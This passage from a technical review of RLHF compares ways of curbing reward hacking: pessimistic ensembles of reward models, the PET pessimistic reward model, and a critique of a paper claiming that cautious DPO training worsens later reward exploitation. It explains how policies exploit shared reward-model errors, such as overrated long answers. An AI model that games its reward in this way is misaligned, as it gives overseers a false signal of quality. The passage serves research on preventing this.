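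The β here is the same as in the KL penalty on the policy, though the two need not match. Using one value for both means that a single number controls both kinds of caution. When the KL penalty is weak, the policy can move far from its starting point, so the formula relies on the reward model that gives the lowest score. The plain average is enough under a strong penalty, because the policy can't exploit much.

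But uncertainty alone doesn't require caution. Another derivation in the same paper averages over the reward's possible values, without an opponent. This reverses both signs in the formula, and at β = 1 the reply would be worth about 3.3, well above the mean. The pessimistic version is the better choice because training selects for overrated replies.

A low score from one model can be enough to stop this search. In the example from the section on KL penalties, the reference gives a bad reply once in 1,000 answers, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10. If four of five models score that reply 10 and the fifth scores it 0, the effective reward at β = 1 is 1.6, and the best policy gives the reply about 0.5% of the time. If all five score it 10, the effective reward is still 10, and the ensemble gives no more protection than a single model.

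Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make the same mistakes, such as overrating long answers, and no formula for combining their scores can detect a mistake they all share. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of their ensembles to such shared errors, since the four members differed only in their random seed. GARDO's extra models have a better chance of revealing an error because they were built for other purposes, but they can also give an image a low score for reasons unrelated to the task.

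The formula also assumes that disagreement between the models reflects how wrong they may be. Hahami and colleagues stress that this assumption needs checking. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the formula works in training.

### A reward model that lowers its own false peaks

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model r and continues to train it by minimising

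$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{best-of-}n(r)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,L_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

In each round, the current reward model scores n replies from a fixed policy, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring reply relative to a typical reply from the reference policy. The training objective also includes the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons, with weight λ.

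If the chosen reply scores highly because raters preferred many replies like it, lowering its score makes the model predict those preferences worse. The last term penalises that error, which limits how far the score drops. A high score that is only a guess falls because the comparisons don't support it. Conservative Q-learning treats a critic in much the same way.

Xu and colleagues claim that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model needs no KL penalty. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n selection beat human-written summaries in 32.0% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A policy they trained with PPO and no KL penalty moved far from the data in KL terms but still did about as well as or better than DPO and χPO. On film reviews, where the true reward was available, it scored significantly higher than the competing methods.

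The PPO result is the stronger evidence for the claim, because best-of-n selection can't move far from its starting policy however the reward model behaves. It only chooses among replies that policy has written. The proof, however, covers only best-of-n selection, where selecting with PET's reward model does about as well as selecting with any other, provided the comparisons cover the replies the other model would select.

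PPO can learn replies that the starting policy would almost never write. PET probably did not sample such replies during training, so it would not have lowered their scores directly. These replies turned out well on two tasks, which is encouraging, but a KL penalty may still be a useful safeguard on other tasks.

### Does a cautious start make reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution in the first stage of training can backfire in the second. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences, with penalty weights of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 (higher is more cautious). They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how many answers were correct.

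To measure the damage, Sahoo and colleagues divide the learned reward and the accuracy each by its starting value, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up the positive differences over time. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest for the most cautious start. Their explanation is that a high penalty makes the policy's replies less varied, which pushes them into regions where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

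This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' result, because PET makes the reward pessimistic, whereas here the starting policy was conservative and the reward was a plain average with no pessimism. A conservative start could still be harmful, but the experiment is too weak to show it.

The experiment compared three settings on one combination of models, with no reported repeats. Three numbers can come in six orders, so the results would rise steadily by chance one time in six. The paper nevertheless claims statistical significance at the 5% level. The weight that controlled caution in the first stage also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious start from that of a stronger penalty later on.

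The measure of damage is also problematic. The difference was negative most of the time, which means that accuracy had grown more, relative to its starting value, than the learned reward had. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the opposite, with the reward overestimating true performance. In the run with the lowest penalty, the difference fell to −3 million, a value that only division by a number extremely close to zero can produce.

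A likely cause is that the first test of this policy found no correct answers. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as a roughly three-million-fold increase. Any later correct answer would therefore make the difference hugely negative and hide any damage. The least cautious policy may have the lowest total for this reason alone.

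Most of the measurements also fail to support the proposed mechanism. The variety of the policies' word choices, measured as entropy, was almost the same after all three first stages, at 0.81 to 0.82, and rose slightly for the most cautious policy in the second stage. That policy's replies were closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' replies, rather than further away. The paper states that entropy falls as the penalty grows, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result. One measurement does fit the explanation, because the reward models' scores differed more on the cautious policies' replies, with an average spread of 2.09 at the highest penalty and 1.80 at the lowest.

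Sahoo and colleagues also recommend keeping the penalty weight below about 1.08, the value at which a curve fitted to the damage totals crosses a chosen limit. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three points, so it would have matched almost any rising totals perfectly, as they partly concede. A better test would use the same second-stage penalty for every policy, repeat each run several times and report the raw accuracy alongside the learned reward.
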